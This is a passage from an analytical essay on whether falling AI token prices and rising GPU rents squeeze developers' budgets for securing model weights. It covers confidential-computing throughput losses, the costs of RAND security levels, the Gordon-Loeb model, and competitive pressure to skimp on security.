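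OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before it launched GPT-5 and made a gross profit of about $2 billion in the four months after. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months of the launch. Serving produced a surplus, but the earlier research spending was more than twice as large, so none of the surplus was left for security.

### Rising GPU rents

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) gives the strongest case for premise 2. The price of renting GPUs rose during 2026 while the price of tokens fell. Phillips concludes that AI already costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is widening.

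The conclusion does not follow from these two prices alone. Rent is a price per hour, while the margin depends on the cost per token:

compute cost per token = rent per GPU-hour ÷ tokens generated per GPU-hour

The host in the earlier example paid $20 an hour for its server, or 20 cents per million tokens. If the rent rises to $30 but better software doubles the server's output, the cost falls to 15 cents.

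Ramp's index of effective prices fell 41% between March and early September 2026. To keep margins the same, each GPU would have had to generate 1.7 times as many tokens if rents were unchanged, or twice as many if rents rose 20%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a threefold yearly gain from better models and software. That is equivalent to 1.7 times in six months, just enough to maintain margins if rents did not rise.

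That comparison is rough. The threefold gain is in the cost of a fixed level of performance up to November 2025, and developers have since introduced more expensive models that may need more computing per token. But part of the fall in Ramp's index came from cached tokens, which cost less to serve. Margins on many tokens probably shrank over the summer, but the evidence doesn't show that developers serve them at a loss. Anthropic's margin was 85% in the first half, which suggests that it could have fallen a long way without reaching that point.

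Long contracts also delay the effect of higher rents, because a developer that fixed its price two years ago pays the new rent only on capacity it adds. Anthropic was still heavily exposed to higher rents, because short-term contracts made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter. It hopes to replace that capacity with cheaper long-term supply as new data centres open.

### Whether usage growth makes up for lower prices

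Investors who are more optimistic than Phillips expect volume to rescue margins. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, argues that Anthropic's margins could grow while its average token price falls, because new chips produce many more tokens from each watt of power. What a developer earns from a watt of capacity depends on four things:

revenue per watt = price per token × tokens per watt × share of capacity in use × share of that use sold to customers

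If the price per token halves and new chips triple the tokens produced per watt, revenue per watt rises by 50%. The margin improves unless the cost per watt also rises by at least 50%.

Higher usage can also lower the cost per token on existing chips. Reading the weights from GPU memory for every token is slow, so providers group requests and use each reading to serve many customers at once (PitchBook, 2026). A server that handles 40 requests together produces 40 tokens per reading instead of one. A busy service can therefore make a profit at a price where a service with few requests would lose money.

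After a 41% price cut, usage has to rise by 69% just to keep revenue level. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter despite the $600 million it lost to price cuts, so additional sales brought in about $6 billion. That is about ten times the amount lost, although much of the growth might have happened without the cuts.

Phillips accepts that cheaper tokens have increased usage but argues that AI companies need revenue, and that spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian of Ramp told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are slowing their spending the most. Resistance to AI spending had started before the summer's price cuts. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, which found that AI had not delivered the value they expected.

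Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. If that explanation is right, the slowdown is little evidence of how customers respond to price. Growth of 47% in three months is still enough to offset substantial price cuts, but nobody, including Anthropic, expects that rate to continue for long.

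### Compute that a developer cannot cancel

Usage growth matters more when a developer has committed in advance to a fixed compute bill. Suppose it owes $40 million a month for compute and sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $10 per million, which gives it $100 million in revenue and a 60% margin. If the price halves and sales stay the same, revenue falls to $50 million and the margin to 20%. Selling twice as many tokens from the same machines would restore the margin to 60%, and selling three times as many would raise it to 73%.

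Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About half falls due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Not all of this is binding, because about $213.8 billion belongs to agreements with termination rights or unmet conditions, such as the supplier first raising the money, according to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*. Tully, working from the first version of the prospectus, found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of $630 billion in compute deals. By contrast, Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, and by the end of September customers had contracted for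 only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

Anthropic's first large compute payments, totaling $69.8 billion, are due in the year starting October 2026. That is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute costs, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year. Sacra estimated that sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. If the average token price fell by another 40%, Anthropic would have to sell about two and a half times as many tokens as in October to reach $120 billion. That target is approximate because Anthropic may pay for a chip at once but spread the expense over several years.

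These commitments protect Anthropic from rising rents but expose it to falling demand. They could also push prices down further. A developer that has to pay for idle machines anyway gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of running them, so several developers with spare capacity could cut prices well below the full cost of a token. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) thinks Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending. A company that falls short of such a target may look for savings everywhere, including in security.

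### Companies that only host models

If all hosts of open-weight models rent GPUs at the market rate, higher rents raise everyone's costs and should eventually raise their prices. Until prices rise, a host with an old contract does well, while one that rents by the month may lose money. The typical host's margin is already thin, so it has less margin to lose than Anthropic does when token prices fall across the market.

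Thin margins at these companies do little to support the wider argument, because the companies have no secret weights to protect. The exceptions are cloud companies that also serve secret models for their developers, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Claude. They do have weights to protect, but a price war in open-weight models affects only a small part of their business.

### Where the premise holds

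Premise 2 is most convincing for the leading developers' cheapest models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% but announced savings of only about 30% per token. If it had no other savings, a serving margin of 85% before the cut would have fallen to 48%, and a margin below about 71% would have become a loss.

The case is weaker for flagships such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, because input and output prices in their class had not changed. More expensive GPUs and Anthropic's price cut for cached input could still reduce margins on such models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, which sit between the two tiers, are now cheaper than the models they replaced. Whether their margins are lower depends on how much less computing they need, which neither company has disclosed.

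Lower prices did not mean lower margins for Anthropic as a whole up to June 2026. In the third quarter they contributed to a lower margin, but expensive compute reduced it more. OpenAI's margin was already falling in 2025, before its largest price cuts, and the Luna price cut has probably put more pressure on it.

Cheap models are the least worth stealing, but lower margins on them could still affect how well a developer protects its best models, because the developer pays for both kinds of model from one budget. The size of the effect depends on the share of revenue that cheap models bring in and on how much security adds to the cost of a token.

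## What confidential computing costs per token

Premise 3 is that security adds a material cost to serving. Outsiders can measure one part of that cost, confidential computing, because anyone with a suitable server can run the same model with the protection on and off and compare how many tokens it produces. In published tests, the protection has reduced token output by anywhere from nothing to more than half. Most of that variation comes from the server's software, which a developer can change.

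### How a protected server starts up

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the cloud company's software for running virtual machines, can normally read each machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor doesn't have. Intel and AMD sell CPUs that can do this, and NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPU.

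The weights become readable only after attestation, a check on what the machine is running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (2026) describes the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The server starts the confidential virtual machine. The GPU checks its firmware as it boots and opens an encrypted session with its driver inside the virtual machine.
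2. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report of their hardware and software.
3. A program in the virtual machine sends both reports to a key broker, an outside service that controls the key to the encrypted weights.
4. The broker passes the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with a list of approved values. It can also ask NVIDIA or Intel to verify their own hardware.
5. If everything matches, the broker releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

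The GPU signs its report with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture and that no software can read. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

The server then reads prompts and generates tokens as usual, except that the GPU can no longer fetch data directly from the CPU's memory. Instead, the CPU encrypts each prompt and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU retrieves the prompt and decrypts it, and the answer returns by the same route. On servers with several GPUs from Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after Hopper, the GPUs also encrypt the data they send one another.

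### What it protects against

Confidential computing mainly protects model weights from whoever runs the machine. A developer that rents servers abroad can withhold its decryption key from any machine running unapproved software. NVIDIA also proposes using it to put a secret model on a customer's own servers while the developer keeps control of the weights.

NVIDIA says the design does not cover flaws in the serving program or the security of networks and storage outside the protected machine, among other things. Attestation can show that a server is running the approved program, but that program may still have bugs. The design also offers little protection against an employee of the developer who is authorized to approve a different program.

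Protection against physical access is weaker, and sources disagree on whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the hardware keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory and protects them even from someone with physical access, but they tested only speed. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, agree with Jain and colleagues that the weights in GPU memory are unencrypted. Their employer, Phala, nevertheless advertises in *Confidential LLMs* that all GPU memory is encrypted. If Yin and Wang are right, the weights are safe only while the hardware remains intact, so a developer still needs to control who can physically reach its servers.

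Confidential computing has a further gap on servers with several GPUs. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, customers could not verify the software that controls the connections between GPUs, so they had to trust the cloud company with it.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode causes delays when the chips communicate, but it hardly slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300, a top Blackwell GPU, multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed in this mode. The weights cross the encrypted link only when the model loads.

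The CPU sends the GPU instructions, such as to multiply two matrices. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode on a B200. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent about 185 instructions per step, where a step gives every request in the batch its next token. With a model of 9 billion weights and a batch of eight requests, the delays lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, so the server produced a third fewer tokens per second.

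Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of instructions once and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In a simplified test program, recording the whole step reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%. vLLM already records parts of each step, but it splits the recording at every layer of a certain type, so 185 instructions remain.

Confidential mode also makes the CPU wait after each step until the new tokens have been copied from the GPU, and the GPU runs out of work in the meantime. On an ordinary server, the CPU prepares the next step during the copy while the GPU keeps working. Asad and Grunseid saw this slowdown with SGLang, another serving program, on a model with 8 billion weights. With 64 simultaneous requests, GPU utilisation dropped from 74% to 57%, and throughput fell by 39%.

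NVIDIA has developed patches for SGLang that move the waiting to a separate thread so the main program can continue. Using these patches and a larger model, Asad and Grunseid measured a median loss of 1.2% and a maximum loss of 6.5% on one GPU across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

Agents can face a related delay because much of what they send is cached input. When GPU memory is full, a server may move its saved calculations to CPU memory and fetch them back when the agent sends its next request. In one such test by Yin and Wang, confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Changing one vLLM setting cut it to 413 milliseconds.

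Large models add traffic between GPUs, and encrypting it reduced the available bandwidth by 10–18% in Asad and Grunseid's tests. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) also measured a delay of 10–15 microseconds on each small exchange. They found almost the same delay on Hopper GPUs, which do not encrypt this traffic, so they attribute it to NVIDIA's firmware. Serving software cannot remove such delays, but it can reduce the number of exchanges.

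### Why large batches and long answers help

Much of the added time is the same for every step, however many requests the GPU is handling. If a step normally takes *T* milliseconds and confidential mode adds *t*, the throughput loss *h* is:

*h* = *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

In the vLLM example, *t* is 2.3 milliseconds and *T* is 4.5, so the loss is 34%. If a larger batch lengthened the normal step to 20 milliseconds and *t* stayed the same, the loss would be 10%. Verma and Drean saw this effect with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on eight B300s. Throughput was 52% of normal with one request and a short prompt, and 70% with 32 requests and long prompts.

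Long answers help for a different reason. GPUs that share a model exchange a lot of data while they read the prompt, and encrypting it causes a delay once per request. The more tokens the answer contains, the less this delay adds to each. Asad and Grunseid ran a model of 229 billion weights on eight B200s, with 32 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens:

| Length of answer | Throughput loss |
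|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Another single run at 2,048 tokens showed a loss of 4.8%, but repeated runs settled at about 3%.

Larger batches stop helping once better software has removed most of the fixed delay. On the same eight GPUs, the loss was about zero with up to eight simultaneous requests and rose to 5.4% with 64, because encrypted traffic between GPUs took a growing share of the time. Longer prompts can raise or lower the loss, depending on how the developer divides the model among the GPUs. With one arrangement, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, divided so that the GPUs exchanged less data, it fell from 11% to 2%.

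### Results on Hopper GPUs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested models of 8 to 70 billion weights on single H100 and H200 GPUs. Confidential computing reduced performance by less than 7% for most typical requests, and by almost nothing for the largest model on the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4–8% on the H100. The losses shrank as batches and prompts grew.

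*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found higher losses on a rented Google Cloud server with one H100. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculated as a share of the lower, protected throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

The larger model lost more, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. This may be because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for any one token, so the GPU does less arithmetic per token than it does for Mistral-7B. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause. They also had Secure Boot, a check on startup software, switched off, so their figures are for an incompletely secured server.

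The worst Hopper results come from a server that kept changing models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched between three small models, with room for only one at a time. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, which means protection reduced it by 31–41%. Once a model had loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. The delay came from moving the weights across the encrypted link at every change.

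A developer that keeps a popular model in memory for days would rarely face this loading delay. Better loading software can also shorten it. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a model with 120 billion weights onto a protected B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds.

### Results on Blackwell GPUs

On Blackwell, the losses depend heavily on whether someone has adapted the serving software to confidential mode. In this table, "stock" means unmodified software and "patched" means software adapted in this way:

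| Test | GPUs | Model | Software | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | Stock SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Patched SGLang | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B | Stock vLLM | 13–14% |
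| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Two models that use only some of their weights per token | Stock vLLM | 25–28% |
| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4 31B | Stock vLLM | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | Stock vLLM | 30–57% |

Verma and Drean also tried serving software that NVIDIA had tuned for confidential mode, and the time per token rose by as little as 1%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%.

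The measured loss also depends on the baseline. Yin and Wang's default vLLM setup produced 4,522 tokens a second without confidential computing and 3,550 with it, a loss of 21%. Turning off the feature that prepares the next step early raised protected output to 4,104 tokens a second. That is 1% below an unprotected server with the feature off, but 9% below one with it on. Cost estimates should use the 9% figure, since a developer without confidential computing would leave the feature on. In a separate test with 512 simultaneous requests, a patch of about 30 lines cut the loss to 8.3%, but Yin and Wang lost access to the server before they could repeat the test.

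Faster GPUs can make the loss larger, because they shorten the arithmetic but not the delays around it. The same workload that lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU lost about 26% on a B300, although the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM. Speculative decoding, in which the server guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together, can also make the slowdown worse because it requires extra exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it roughly tripled the slowdown on one Blackwell GPU, to about 70%.

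Most of these testers have a commercial interest in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Phala and Tinfoil sell confidential hosting. Phala employs Yin and Wang and also took part in the 2024 Hopper study, and Tinfoil is Verma and Drean's company. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a similar business. Such companies benefit from low figures, so the high losses that Phala and Tinfoil published for stock software are fairly credible. The low figures for patched software are less credible, because all three companies reporting them have an interest in the result and many of the measurements are single runs.

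The published tests also cover only single servers. Large services often process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another, sending the saved calculations from the first to the second over a fast network. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks the direct route between the network and GPU memory, so the data has to pass through the CPUs, but they did not measure the effect. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection across 72 GPUs, as VentureBeat reported, but public measurements of its speed are lacking.

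Confidential mode tends to reduce performance more in training than in well-tuned serving. Asad and Grunseid put the training loss at 10–13% on eight B200s, and Verma and Drean measured losses of 18–32% on eight-GPU servers. Developers may need confidential mode less for training, though, because they manage their training clusters closely.

### What the loss does to margins

If confidential mode reduces throughput by a fraction *h*, a developer needs 1 ÷ (1 − *h*) times as many machines to sell the same number of tokens. A 25% loss therefore requires a third more machines. If *c* is the share of revenue that the developer already spends on compute for serving, its serving margin falls by:

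margin lost = *c* × *h* ÷ (1 − *h*)

| Throughput loss | Extra machines | Margin lost if compute is 50% of revenue | Margin lost if compute is 15% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 3% | 3% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 8% | 9% | 4.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 25% | 33% | 16.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 39% | 64% | 32.0 points | 9.6 points |

The 15% column is close to Anthropic's position in the first half of 2026, when serving customers cost it $2.4 billion. If it had spent all of that on unprotected NVIDIA GPUs, switching to confidential mode would have cost about $74 million at a 3% loss and $800 million at 25%. The difference is more than $700 million every six months, so a developer of that size could afford a large team to adapt its software and reduce the loss. Losses of 25% or more are therefore a poor guide to what a leading developer would pay in the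 long run, and are more relevant to a small company that runs unmodified software.

The formula assumes that extra machines cost the same as existing ones. When GPUs are scarce, a developer may have to rent them on expensive short-term contracts. If these cost 50% more than the average machine, the developer loses 50% more margin. Spare capacity reduces the loss. When Yin and Wang sent requests to a B300 at a low fixed rate, they measured a loss of only 1.1%, because the GPU had time to catch up between requests. But the developer still needs enough machines for its busiest hours, and Wang and colleagues found that one of the two models they tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

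Confidential computing reduces throughput, which raises the computing cost of each token by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Falling token prices therefore do not necessarily make it less affordable. The loss in profit margin grows only when token prices fall faster than computing costs.

OpenAI's price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna may be such a case. Under the earlier assumptions, the cut raised compute from 15% to about 52% of Luna's revenue. A 3% throughput loss would then reduce margin by 1.6 percentage points instead of 0.5, and a 25% loss would reduce it by 17 points instead of 5. But confidential mode is set on each GPU, so a developer that wants it only to protect weights could turn it on for its flagship and leave it off for a model like Luna.

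## How much a developer has reason to spend on protecting weights

With well-adapted software, confidential computing reduces a developer's token output by a few per cent. The other costs of protecting weights are harder to measure, and much of that spending does not grow with the number of tokens sold.

### The rest of the bill

A developer first needs staff, both engineers to adapt its software and monitor its systems and people to test its defences by attacking them. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes an elite outside team that tries to break in with access to the design and code. At SL4, the developer's own staff must be able to find software flaws that nobody has reported. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-timers in 2022. By February 2024 it had a few dozen people and was about to double.

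Such a team costs about the same no matter how many tokens the developer sells. If it costs $200 million a year and the developer sells 1,000 trillion tokens in that time, it adds 20 cents to the cost of each million tokens, or 10 cents if sales double. A fixed cost therefore takes a larger share of revenue only when total revenue falls, which doesn't necessarily happen when the price per token falls.

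Total spending on buildings and guards rises with each new site. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for windowless rooms that block radio signals, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the weights. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and they must always enter in pairs. The company must screen them again every 13 months.

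The standard also caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Hardware enforces the cap, so it still works even if a thief controls all the software. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. The server in the earlier example generates 100 million tokens an hour, or about 400 megabytes of text. If the cap allows only that much per hour, copying the weights takes 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. But a site with 1,000 such servers needs to send out 400 gigabytes an hour, and a thief who took over the whole connection could copy the weights in five hours. The cap is most useful for a model with few users. A busy service would have to split its machines into separately capped groups or send out less data, for example by removing the model's reasoning. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought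 the reverse.

| Cost | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Throughput loss | Tokens served |
| Limits on outgoing data | Tokens served from each site |
| Guards, shielding and secure rooms | Number and size of sites |
| Vetting and monitoring | Number of people with access |
| Adapting software and testing defences | Mostly fixed |
| Slower work | Size of the research programme |

The last row, slower research, may be the largest. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage considers delay a bigger problem than direct spending, because researchers who cannot access the weights cannot contribute as much. The SL5 standard bans interactive programming on the machines that hold the weights, so staff must test and sign every program before it runs there. RAND's experts could not agree on whether a developer must reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens.

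A developer can avoid much of the delay that security causes if it protects only its weights and not its research ideas. An engineer can memorise an idea for a better training method and take it elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, finds that protecting such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Thiergart thinks that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. Weights are far too large to memorise, and Brundage points out that almost all uses of a model, including most research, need no direct access to them.

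### Time and money for SL4 and SL5

RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work for SL5 might take years and would probably need help from national security agencies. Ladish, citing RAND's work, estimated that the research alone could take up to five years. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the standard, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Work has to start early because chipmakers must design security features into a chip before manufacturing it, and secure buildings also take years to construct.

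As well as writing requirements, the group is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. Yet *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that without a change of course, AI will probably automate much of AI research before SL5 is ready.

Dollar figures are scarce. Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the government own them. That estimate presumably includes buildings and chips that any large data centre needs, so the extra cost of security would be smaller. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the guess was not well calibrated. A third of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026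 would be almost $5 billion. There appears to be no public estimate of the cost of SL4, although RAND expects it to require sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than SL3.

For a model that customers use, SL5 could also mean lost sales. The task force's standard describes a network with no outside connections, where a developer trains models and uses them internally. Thiergart left open whether a developer could serve a model at SL5, though RAND has since concluded that it could in special facilities. If a developer has to keep a model off the market, it loses everything the model would have earned. Falling token prices reduce that loss, which is the opposite of what the argument from prices predicts.

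### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard model of how much a firm should spend on protecting information. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, use these variables:

- *λ* is the firm's loss if a breach occurs. It corresponds to *L*, the developer's own loss, in the earlier formula.
- *t* is the probability that someone attacks.
- *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
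- *z* is the firm's additional spending on security.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending.

Without more spending, the expected loss is *tvλ*. The firm chooses *z* to make its net benefit as large as possible:

net benefit = *tλ* × [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] − *z*

A developer has reason to keep spending on security until another dollar would lower its expected loss by less than a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of the function *S*, which relates spending to the chance of a breach, they prove that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss expected without that spending.

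A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose every million dollars removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so that *S* = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. Write *E* for the expected loss *tvλ*. The best spending is then ln(*kE*) ÷ *k*, and as a share of the expected loss it is:

*z* ÷ *E* = ln(*kE*) ÷ *kE*

This share peaks when *kE* equals *e*, where the firm spends 1/*e* (37%) of its expected loss and removes 63% of the risk. If security is more effective, the firm can remove most of the risk for less. If security is so much less effective that *kE* is 1 or lower, the firm has no reason to spend anything.

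### What the model implies for stolen weights

Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and the theft would cost it $5 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million a year, so under the model, it has reason to spend at most $184 million on protection. If the total cost to everyone would be $50 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year and the spending limit is $1.84 billion.

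These inputs are invented, but they allow a rough comparison with the costs of security. At a 3% throughput loss, confidential computing would have cost Anthropic about $150 million a year at its scale in early 2026, which is most of the private cap. SL5 facilities that cost $20 billion and lasted ten years would exceed even the social cap, unless theft were more likely or more harmful than the example assumes.

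The best spending may be well below the caps. In the simple case, if security is just effective enough for the developer to spend its full $184 million, that spending lowers the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 3.7%. With the same technology, the best amount for everyone together is about $607 million, which lowers the chance to 0.4%. The developer's shortfall is $423 million a year, much less than the gap between the two caps.

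### Where the 37% limit fails

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that the limit is not universal. It gives a case in which a large enough sum removes the risk completely and the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. A modified version of that case satisfies all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions. Relaxing one technical condition on the smoothness of *S* allows the best spending to get arbitrarily close to 100%. In the example above, the private cap would rise from $184 million to $250 million under the 50% result, or to nearly $500 million with the relaxed condition. It cannot go higher, because a firm that cares only about its average result never spends more than it expects to lose.

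*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits the mathematicians Baryshnikov and Lelarge with finding a general condition under which the 37% limit holds. The condition is roughly that no extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Spending on weight security may well break this condition. RAND warns that strong software defences don't make up for weak physical ones, since a thief needs only one way in. The first $100 million may therefore achieve little against a capable state until the next $100 million closes the remaining gaps. Willemson notes that Kjell Hausken had already found cases that exceed the limit, using functions of this general shape, in which spending at first becomes more effective as it grows.

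Gordon and Loeb also treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a spy agency can decide how hard to try. When the 2022 paper lets the attacker choose how much to spend, the defender's best spending is usually well above what Gordon and Loeb's model predicts.

Other features of the model favour spending less. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, it makes little sense to defend information that is almost certain to be breached. Spending that halves a 50% chance of a successful attack reduces a 99% chance only to 98%. RAND's experts disagreed about whether SL5 is such a case. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operations. A developer that believes the pessimists could rationally defend itself against criminals without trying to stop the most capable states.

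Gordon and Loeb say their model does not cover national assets or catastrophic losses, so the $1.84 billion is a rough guide to what society should spend. It is too low if a theft could lead to a disaster that people would pay far more than its expected cost to avoid.

### How falling prices change the calculation

Falling prices can leave a developer with less cash for security, and they can make its weights less valuable to protect.

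A shortage of cash is a weak explanation for Anthropic. The example's private cap is about an eighth of 1% of the $146.6 billion that the company had available at the end of September 2026, and its social cap is 1.3%. Anthropic would still have about $77 billion after making the $69.8 billion in compute payments due over the following year, without counting new revenue. Only spending on the scale of Nevo's facilities would strain such a company. A shortage of cash more plausibly constrains OpenAI, which has heavy operating losses, and smaller developers.

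A rich developer is more likely to run short of time than of money. Ten more percentage points of growth in the third quarter would have brought Anthropic almost $1.2 billion in revenue. If a security programme delayed a model long enough to lose that much, the loss would be six times the private cap.

The second effect is on the value of the weights, and it does not depend on how much cash the developer has. Suppose a developer expects to earn $25 billion from a model, and a thief who sells copies would take a fifth of that, or $5 billion. If profit per token halves and sales stay the same, the theft would cost the developer $2.5 billion, and the private cap would drop from $184 million to $92 million. If sales double as profit per token halves, the cap would remain $184 million.

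The commercial value of weights also falls quickly. A thief selling tokens from GPT-6 Astra would have had to compete within a month with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a close substitute at a fifth of the price.

The harm to everyone else does not shrink in the same way, because stolen weights are just as useful for writing malware when tokens are cheap. If the developer's loss in the example falls to $2.5 billion and the harm to others stays at $45 billion, the social cap falls only slightly, to $1.75 billion, and goes from ten times the private cap to 19 times. The harm to others does eventually decline, because open-weight models tend to catch up within a year, and a thief then gains little over someone who downloads one.

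This effect on the value of weights is the best support for the argument from prices, but it applies only to models whose value comes from selling tokens. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI gets close to fully automating AI research, the most advanced models will be worth more for the research they do inside the company than for serving customers. Token prices are a poor measure of such a model's value. A thief could use the model to catch up with its owner, so the owner's private loss might rise while token prices fall.

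### The race to skimp

The formula leaves out rivals' choices, which also affect how much a developer has reason to spend. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that competitive pressure can lead AI companies to underinvest in making their systems safe and secure, even when they would all be better off if everyone invested more.

Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and protecting weights properly costs $1 billion. Protection saves the developer that pays for it $0.6 billion in expected losses. It saves the rival $0.6 billion as well, because a stolen copy would take customers from both. But a developer that protects its weights alone works more slowly and loses a further $1 billion of profit to the other. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

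| | B protects | B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | A 10.2, B 10.2 | A 8.6, B 11.6 |
| **A skimps** | A 11.6, B 8.6 | A 10, B 10 |

A earns more by skimping whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both skimp and end up with $10 billion each, although both would prefer $10.2 billion. The table leaves out harm to the public, which makes skimping even worse for society.

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, applies this reasoning to countries. A developer that slows down by 10% for security may lose ground to its rivals, but if all of a country's developers accept the same delay, the country keeps a lead that spies would otherwise erase.

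Some developers' policies fit the race argument. AI Lab Watch, which monitors AI companies' safety practices, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reserved the right to weaken safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on others adopting similar ones. The policies may have changed since, but they show that the companies considered their rivals' behaviour a legitimate reason to do less. AI Lab Watch adds that a company cannot easily prove how secure it is, so even developers that want to cooperate may suspect one another of cutting corners.

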